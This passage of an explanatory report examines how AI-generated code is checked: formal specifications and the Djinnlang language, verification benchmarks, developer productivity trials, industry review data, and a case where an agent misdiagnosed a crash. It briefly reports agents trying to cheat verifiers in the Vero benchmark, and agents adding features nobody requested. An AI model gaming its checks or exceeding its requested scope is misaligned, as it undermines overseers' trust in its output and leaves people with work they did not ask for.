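For `max`, suppose that o₁ and o₂ both meet the constraints. Since o₁ is in the list and nothing in the list is larger than o₂, o₁ ≤ o₂. The same argument with the two swapped gives o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal. A number that meets the constraints exists because a list of one number has a largest member, and each further number either replaces the current largest or doesn't. The last proof shows that the agent's program returns a number that meets the constraints.

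If the programmer leaves out the precondition, existence fails, because no `r` can be in an empty list. Without the line `r in nums`, any large enough number would satisfy the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example of this mistake in ordinary Dafny, where the specification allows the answer 14 for a list that begins 3, 1, 4, 1. Djinnlang would reject that specification because it also allows 15.

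The conditions also reveal that the request to "add error handling" to `share` leaves the result for zero people unspecified. If the constraints cover only the case where `people` is at least 1, they allow any output for zero people, so the proof of unambiguity fails and the program doesn't compile. The programmer has to choose a result for that case or add a precondition that rules it out.

Two models may write very different programs, but if the proofs pass for both, the programs must give the same output for every valid input. The team can therefore discard the code and regenerate it.

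### Three programs and a compiler

The Harvard team tested Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Models drafted the specifications, and the team checked them carefully. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT 6 Astra, each met all 256 obligations. Each agent then had one round to make its programs faster.

Claude Code took about 21 hours and used $1,026 worth of computing at list prices, nearly two thirds of it on the extra speed. Codex took 33 minutes and $47. (The team paid through subscriptions, and Codex's logs leave out one kind of charge, so the prices aren't exactly comparable.) The programs ran at very different speeds, as these times in seconds show:

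| Task | Claude Code, first version | Claude Code, optimised | Codex, first version | Codex, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compress 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| Run a billion interpreter steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

Even the program that crashed had passed the verifier. It ran out of the memory reserved for nested function calls, which the proof assumes is unlimited. Claude Code's optimised programs were between 10 and nearly 370 times faster than Codex's, a difference C programmers rarely see when they switch compilers.

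The team chose these programs partly because their specifications are fairly elegant. The translator djinnc is a harder test, since it has to read files and report errors. Its specification is 4,088 lines of Djinnlang, which produce 2,106 obligations. A model first wrote a temporary translator in Python, and the team checked its output by hand. GPT 6 Astra then wrote 4,715 lines of program and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, using about $1,950 worth of computing. The finished translator regenerated its own obligations exactly and checked its own proofs.

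While the team was drafting that specification, the agent failed to meet four obligations because the draft was wrong. After the team corrected it, the agent built the whole translator in a single run.

### The old program as the specification

Programmers who only want existing code to run faster already have a specification, namely the code. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a function f and asked for a faster function f′, together with a proof that

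∀x: f(x) = f′(x)

The study used Lean, a language in which people can both run programs and prove things about them. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. One original function found square roots by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its replacement called a library function that was 21 times faster. Another tried every subset of a list, and its replacement stored intermediate results and ran more than 4,000 times faster. Most gains were far smaller, and the median function became only 12 per cent faster.

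The team also had agents translate whole applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. In 17 of these, the agent produced 92 proved replacements, which made 47 of 51 typical uses of the applications faster. The average improvement was again about 12 per cent, but the Lean applications were still roughly seven times slower than the originals. The proofs only relate one Lean version to another, so tests are the only evidence that the first Lean version matches the original program.

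Proof still has a clear advantage over tests for this kind of work. In an audit that Ye and colleagues cite, 39.5 per cent of the optimised GPU programs that a test-based system had accepted were incorrect. A proof that the optimised program is equal to the original function rules out such errors, although the optimised program will still contain any bug in the original.

### Whole projects

*P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code by what the model has to write. Three require only the proof, three require the program and the proof, and two require the specification as well.

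Most benchmarks use single functions, but *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 43 multi-file projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, satisfied 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 came next, with 8 projects completed. The hardest specifications often described properties of the whole project, and an agent had to work out the facts they all depended on before it could prove any of them.

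Each agent had 90 minutes per project, and the Claude models were still writing proofs when the time ran out. GPT 6 Astra is newer and had several days for the Djinnlang translator, so the *Vero* results probably understate what agents can now do. However, the agents had people to write and check the specifications, and most software teams don't.

### Specifications that miss the intention

If someone types `n >= r` instead of `n <= r` in the specification of `max`, the function returns the smallest number in the list. The specification is still unambiguous, an answer always exists, and every proof goes through, so the verifier can't detect that the programmer wanted the largest number.

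Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe four ways to misspecify a simple search. Given a sorted list such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the program should return the first position of a number, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there. Djinnlang's conditions would expose two of the mistakes:

| Mistake | Consequence | Djinnlang's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | The specification excludes valid lists with repeats | Both hold, but callers can't pass a list with repeats |
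| The list may be in any order | The program has to handle unsorted lists, so it can't use a fast search | Both hold |
| The result must be a position in the list | A search for 24 has no acceptable answer | Existence fails |
| Any position with the right number will do | A search for 20 may return 1, 2 or 3 | Unambiguity fails |

The team then asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems and tested the specifications against right and wrong inputs and outputs. Many of the tests came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro specified 77.8 per cent of the problems correctly and GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8 per cent. Of 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly, it had solved 153 in Python, so it could evidently write a correct program without being able to state formally what the program should do.

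Some specifications hardly constrain the program at all. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 15,000 specifications that models had written for Java functions and a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7 per cent had no rule about the result, and only 35.6 per cent both fitted most correct runs and excluded most wrong outputs. One specification, for a function that swaps capital and small letters, required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every small letter into Q would have passed. Several of the models are old, but a verifier's acceptance would be equally weak evidence that a newer model's specification was good.

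Results are better in some settings. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) judged 169 of 188 specifications from its own system to be correct or at least defensible. It also found 16 rules that allowed too much in CLEVER, a published benchmark, so professional specification writers make these mistakes too. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), every part of the verified Rust programs had to meet a rule from a separate specification, yet 11 to 15 per cent of the programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation into Rust or in the tests.

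### What a correct specification is worth

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much specifications help with ordinary software maintenance. They took the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and produced a formal specification for each, with a simplified version of the repaired code that provably met it. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix the bugs under several conditions:

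| What the agent had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report and the project | 85.0% |
| The same, and instructions to write and verify its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The places in the code that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. Writing its own specification didn't help the agent, because the specification contained the agent's misunderstandings. When other models checked such specifications, only 56 per cent passed. Most of those that failed described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest.

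The gain from a correct specification should be interpreted cautiously. The models that wrote the specifications had seen the official fix and the hidden tests, so they could include decisions that the bug report had left open. Ma and colleagues tried to remove anything that gave away the fix, but the result still fits the idea that the agent mainly lacked information about what people wanted, which a proof checker can't supply.

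They also had a model search for inputs on which the unaided agent's accepted fixes behaved differently from the official ones. It found such inputs for nearly a third of the accepted fixes. A few of these differences may be harmless, since a bug report can allow more than one fix, but passing the hidden tests is weaker evidence than a proof.

### What the proof leaves out

Djinnlang cannot yet specify how fast a program must run. An agent that must produce a proof may therefore choose a simple program over a fast one. In five *Vero* attempts, the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. An attacker could also look for inputs that make a verified program extremely slow.

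Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a program compares a password with the stored one and stops at the first wrong character. It correctly returns `false` for every wrong password, but it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one character at a time. Djinnlang hides details such as timing by design, and according to the Djinnlang paper, highly timing-sensitive code is likely to stay out of reach.

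Djinnlang also doesn't allow threads, which run at the same time, to share data that changes. Such sharing can cause errors. If two threads each add 50 to a balance of 100, both may read 100 before either writes, and the balance ends up as 150 instead of 200. Verus, a verifier for Rust, does allow this kind of sharing. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of existing Verus proofs for such programs and asked agents to restore them. Four agents using GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 75 to 85 per cent of the single gaps. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing, they repaired only 29 to 47 per cent of the modules. The agents had 20 minutes for each task and didn't have to write the programs or the specifications.

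The checker may have bugs too. A Djinnlang user has to trust djinnc's translation, the Dafny verifier, the theorem prover Dafny relies on and the code that connects the program to files and the screen. Verifiers are generally reliable, but an agent that keeps trying until the verifier accepts its proof is unusually likely to exploit any weakness. The *Vero* graders had to screen for this. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved, they rejected about 14 per cent because it had tried to cheat. A false proof that gets through may go unnoticed if nobody reads the code.

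A failed compilation can also be hard to understand. When a C programmer types `peple`, the compiler reports the misspelled name. When an agent runs out of time on a Djinnlang proof, the programmer can't tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is difficult, or the model is too weak. The Harvard team didn't encounter this problem with its four programs, but four is a small sample.

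### Whether this is programming again

The Harvard team concedes that programmers will still make mistakes, in specifications instead of programs, but expects the verifier to catch many of them, because a programmer can state the same intention in several ways and the verifier will find any contradiction. For example, the specification of a function that prints numbers calculates each digit and also requires every character to be at most `9`. If the programmer types 100 instead of 10 in the calculation, the two constraints conflict.

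The team also argues that specifications are closer to how people think. For example, a programmer can specify sorting without describing a method, by requiring the output to have the same numbers as the original list in ascending order. To specify a function that reads a number from text, the programmer can write that it returns whichever number would print as that text.

The team more or less considers this to still be programming. They say that the difference between a specification language and a programming language becomes "essentially meaningless" when a specification is unambiguous and a model can implement it. Parnas would probably have recognised this as another case of programming in a higher-level language.

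A specification isn't always shorter than its program. The three test specifications have 317 lines in total, while Codex's first versions of the programs have 335, not counting proofs. The compressor's specification is longer than Codex's code for it. But Claude Code's optimised programs have 2,433 lines, so a specification saves much more reading when the program has to be fast. The translator's specification is nearly as long as its program, partly because the team deliberately repeated itself.

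An unambiguous specification also has to settle more than many customers need. Someone who would accept either 1.6 or 1.609 as the number of kilometres in a mile still has to pick one, and must also decide the exact wording of every error message. Even C is less strict, since it lets a compiler choose whether `sum` prints `ab` or `ba`. The Harvard team wants to relax the rule for choices that don't matter, but the programmer would then have to know which choices those are. A complete specification for a note-taking app would have to cover everything the app does in response to its user, and most people who ask an agent for such an app are hoping to avoid that work.

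## The cost of checking generated code in practice

Few teams write formal specifications, so most check an agent's code by testing and reading it. The verification burden is the work of establishing that generated code does what somebody wanted. It is hard to measure because developers rarely record how long they spend checking. Most of the evidence comes from related measures, such as how long whole tasks take, how many changes a project's maintainers would accept, and how long changes wait for review.

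### Timing developers with and without AI

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

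Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Checking therefore seems to explain only part of the slowdown.

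METR assigned the tasks at random, so the slowdown is unlikely to come from developers using AI on their harder tasks. But the result applies to experienced developers working on code they knew well, with models that are now several generations old.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026). By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new participants needed 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

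METR thinks these estimates are unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial would show no saving.

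METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One who joined completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

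Both trials measured the time until the developer considered the task finished. That time includes whatever checking the developer chose to do, but not any time spent later on bugs that customers find.

### What maintainers would accept

Another way to find out how much checking is left is to have a project's maintainers review an agent's finished code. METR (2026) did this with agents' solutions to the bug reports in SWE-benchVerified. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

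The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's result by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Claude models had fewer serious faults, and more of their rejected changes were rejected only for poor style. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse.

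These maintainers would have approved only 68 per cent of the code that their own projects had already accepted, although on average they considered it about 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. Human review therefore seems to be a rather inconsistent way to catch what the tests miss, at least for the last details.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the result doesn't establish the limit of what the models could do. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

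The coding-agent company Cognition has built a benchmark around the same question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A task has some "blockers", conditions a maintainer would insist on, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The grading also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't be testing for it.

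In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n";
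std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard place for error messages. But the change was blocked because if someone later makes the function write warnings to a file, the second version will put the first line in the file and leave the other on the screen.

A team that keeps agent-generated code has to check how easily a person or an agent can change it later, even if it works now. Compiler output doesn't need this check because programmers rarely edit it.

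The latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), sets larger tasks and has 43 per cent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the existing code although nobody has stated them. For example, the request may mention a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared on both versions, including these:

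| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2. This doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 50.9 per cent of its changes, because

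average score = share of changes with no blocker × average score of those changes

If changes that clear every blocker score 90 per cent on average (an invented figure), then about 55 per cent of Fable 5.2's changes cleared every blocker. Cognition deliberately chose hard tasks, so agents presumably do better on everyday work.

Cognition sells a coding agent, doesn't publish the tasks, and uses a language model to grade some of the criteria. But it also checked the maintainers' own work. Its reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted in 80 per cent of the tasks, often because a review had found an unusual case that the original change missed. In one of these tasks, an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

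### Review times and failures across companies

Records from many companies cover far more work than any trial, but it is hard to infer causes from them because teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways. The best-known source is DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals. DORA (2025) found that teams that had adopted AI delivered changes faster, reversing the previous year's result, but that their software was also less stable. In the comparison behind this, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), two people have the same traits, environment and processes, and the one who uses AI more will report more instability but also better performance by the whole organisation.

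Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls and expects fewer problems in teams with strong automated tests and quick feedback. That is plausible, but a survey of people's impressions can't establish it.

DORA's newest report, from May 2026, looks at the return on money spent on AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about it, says that in the report's model the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a company adopts AI. That rate is the share of releases that cause a failure somebody has to deal with at once, for instance by reverting the change. The higher rate also applies to more releases, so a company that went from 100 releases a month to 200 would go from 5 failures a month to 12.

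The same post gives two much larger figures. Incidents per pull request rose by 242 per cent, and monthly incidents rose by nearly 60 per cent. These can't both describe a typical company. If monthly incidents grew to 1.6 times their old number and incidents per pull request to 3.42 times, pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post also says that teams complete more work with AI. The two figures probably come from different groups of teams or different kinds of average, so they are useful mainly as evidence that both measures rose.

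The result also depends on when a company measures productivity. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), a podcast episode on the report, mentions that productivity dips in the first one to three months before output climbs. A company that measures in its second month may therefore conclude that AI has made things worse.

Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that pull requests are spending much longer in review. In its 2026 data, which cover 22,000 developers, the median time in review was up 441 per cent, compared with a rise of 91 per cent in its 2025 data. The number of pull requests merged without any review was up 31 per cent.

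A pull request that waits four days before somebody reads it for ten minutes has spent four days in review, so this is mainly a measure of queues. Queues grow very quickly when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes that reviewers can handle in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If they can handle 10 and receive 8, a change takes half a day on average. If they receive 9.6, it takes two and a half days. An increase of 20 per cent in the number of changes has made reviews five times longer, although each change takes no more effort to read than before. Faros also found that developers completed 66 per cent more "epics", or large pieces of planned work, so the queues had evidently not stopped teams from delivering.

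CircleCI's service runs automatic builds and tests on code changes. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports on more than 22 million of these runs from August 2026. The share of successful runs on main branches, which hold the shared version of a project's code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing failed runs sooner. But most teams weren't shipping any faster. They were starting work faster than they finished it. Since the first quarter, activity had grown by 40 per cent on the separate branches where developers prepare changes, compared with 17 per cent on main branches. These records can show that more changes pass their tests, but not whether the changes do what people wanted.

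Developers complain about checking. In an Atlassian survey reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. A survey of over 1,100 developers, summarised in Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, found that verification was a new bottleneck, though Sonar sells tools for checking code and so has an interest in this finding. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports similar pressure on reviewers in research by JetBrains. People also judge their own speed badly, as METR's first trial showed. The drop in Atlassian's survey might mean that AI now saves less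 time, or that people have stopped noticing savings they are used to.

### Reports from teams

Attendees at the Thoughtworks retreat concluded that verification is now the bottleneck. Fowler writes that agents tend to add features nobody requested. In one example from the retreat, a team spent three days trying to find out who had asked for such a feature and whether anyone wanted to keep it. The feature may well have worked, in which case tests of the requested behaviour would probably not have flagged it.

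Another company encouraged staff outside its IT department to build their own applications with AI. The resulting mass of unmanaged software alarmed the company, which is now building a platform to control it without losing the useful programs. Retreat attendees also thought the gap between executives' and engineers' expectations was a bigger risk than any technical limitation. These accounts are good evidence that such problems can happen, but they don't establish how common the problems are.

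Filestage, which makes software for reviewing documents and videos, has had a better experience. Its developers went from merging about 200 pull requests a month to about 300, with no increase in bug reports, according to *Writing code by hand is over, forever* (Capella Sánchez, 2026). Each developer has a $20 monthly subscription to an agent of their choice. If the changes are of similar size, bug reports per change have fallen by about a third.

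Every change at Filestage has to pass automatic checks. These look for type errors, duplicated code and departures from the house style, run tests that cover 100 per cent of the code, and try out the whole application as a user would. Capella Sánchez now thinks it is irresponsible to merge a change without an AI review as well, and wonders whether that review and the automatic checks might eventually be enough without a person. The extra changes exceeded the limits of a free service that the tests relied on, which broke the checks for the company's engineers. They also required more resources for a shared database.

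Tests with full coverage can still miss bugs, since a single test of `share(10, 2)` runs every line of the original `share`. The trial of the whole application is probably a better check, because it compares what a user sees with what somebody expected them to see.

Bug reports are also an incomplete measure, since users have to notice and report a bug, and some bugs take months to appear. There was no similar team without agents to compare Filestage with. Still, the case shows that a team can merge 50% more changes without a visible rise in bugs, which is consistent with Google Cloud's view that strong automated tests are the deciding factor.

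### Two projects with very different checks

The difficulty of checking generated code depends heavily on the oracle, as Carlini's C compiler and a bug fix at Trail of Bits show. The compiler was by far the larger job, at 100,000 lines of code, but it was easier to check than the bug fix. C has a published standard, and GCC's developers had already written thousands of small test programs with known results. The agents could run these repeatedly, and a failure usually pointed to one feature of the language.

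The Linux kernel was harder because it is a single large program. If the compiler gets one file wrong, the whole kernel may fail to start, and the failure doesn't show which file is to blame. Every agent ran into the same bug, and they overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference compiler for a random selection of the files and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel then worked, the problem wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test software could switch more of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. Different agents could then work on different files, and nobody had to read any code to decide whether a repair was right.

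These tests had gaps, but GCC also served as a reference when Regehr later had the remaining bugs repaired.

The Trail of Bits case began with a crash in Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied between two repositories. A developer using it asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, because too many nested calls can exhaust the memory Python sets aside for them. Claude rewrote the function as a loop and submitted a detailed bug report and a long pull request.

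The engineer who wrote Vendetect reviewed the change. He hadn't worked on that function for months, and Claude's explanation seemed plausible to him. The change did stop the crash, but it also broke the function's logic, so the output disappeared and the project's unit tests failed.

The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, and macOS treats such names as the same by default. When Vendetect called Git, Git reported an error, which Vendetect passed on with a stack trace. The function was not at fault, because the data it received couldn't make it call itself more than a few times.

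"The crash is gone" is a very weak oracle, since a program that does nothing would also pass. The unit tests were a better one, and running them would have shown that the agent's repair had broken something, but not the real cause of the crash. To find that, the engineer went back to the original code, reproduced the crash and spent some minutes debugging it. He also knew what data the function could receive, which nobody had written down where Claude would find it.

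This is only one incident, and Trail of Bits sells security reviews. A newer agent might well have run the tests without being asked. But most business software is more like Vendetect than a C compiler. A company that wants a new payroll program rarely has a published standard for it, thousands of tests other people have written, or a second program that already gives the right answers.

### Whether people keep the ability to check

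The engineer caught Claude's mistake partly because he had written Vendetect himself. If agents write most new code, fewer reviewers will have that advantage. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a related worry, that developers learn less when they use AI, in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI users finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who mostly had it write the code.

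The trial measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar library in a single session, so it can't show whether an experienced programmer loses skills over years of working with agents. The assistant answered questions in a chat window rather than working through the task alone, as a coding agent would. Retreat attendees were worried about beginners too, and their report says organisations are running into a "real apprenticeship crisis".

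In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories where machines did most of the work and people watched them. Haldar explains in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that automation takes over the easy, regular parts of a job and leaves people to step in suddenly during rare emergencies, without the practice that the routine work used to provide. Haldar thinks today's imperfect agents put programmers in this position.

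Better agents may make it worse. Let w be the share of changes that are still wrong after the tests, d the share of those errors that a reviewer notices, H the average harm that one of them would do, and r the cost of reading a change. Reading every change is worth the money only if

w × d × H > r

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that reading a change takes 15 minutes and costs $25, and that reviewers notice half of the errors. If 2.2 per cent of changes are wrong, reading them saves money if the average error would cost more than about $2,300. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the average error must cost more than $50,000. At that rate, people could reasonably stop reading the code for a note-taking app, much as they stopped reading compiler output, but keep reading the code for a payroll system.

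However, d is unlikely to stay the same. If 0.1 per cent of changes are wrong, someone who reads 20 a week will come across about one error a year. It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare, and a reviewer who no longer writes code may not recognise one. Automated tests don't depend on a reviewer's attention, so it may be better to spend the time improving them.

Haldar thinks forgetting how code works isn't always a loss. Programmers have started to call it "cognitive debt" when agents write code faster than people can absorb it. Haldar points out that businesses borrow on purpose, and a start-up may sensibly give up some understanding to test its product sooner. Nobody has ever understood every layer of a system. Someone who builds an app in Swift or Python can't keep the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the physics of its circuits in mind. Abstractions exist so that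 people can safely forget such things, and in Haldar's view people only need to understand the layer that matters for the decision they are making.

Haldar also considers an opposing argument from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who wrote in 1985 that what matters most about a program is its programmers' theory of it, meaning their understanding of why it is built the way it is and how it can change. Naur considered a program dead once the people who held that theory were gone, even if it still ran. Haldar agrees that losing the theory is dangerous. He also accepts that in most cases a team can't yet throw away an agent's code and regenerate it with confidence, although he thinks this is already possible for some kinds of app.

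His reply works well for the layers he lists, because somebody understands each of them. An app developer doesn't need to know how LLVM assigns registers, because LLVM's developers do. But if an agent writes a payroll program for one company and nobody there learns how it works, no specialist elsewhere will know either.

Another agent can read the program and explain it, and retreat attendees found that models help operations staff understand unfamiliar code. But if the program treats one group of employees differently and the reason was given only in a conversation that nobody saved, the company will have to ask whether anyone in the payroll department remembers it.
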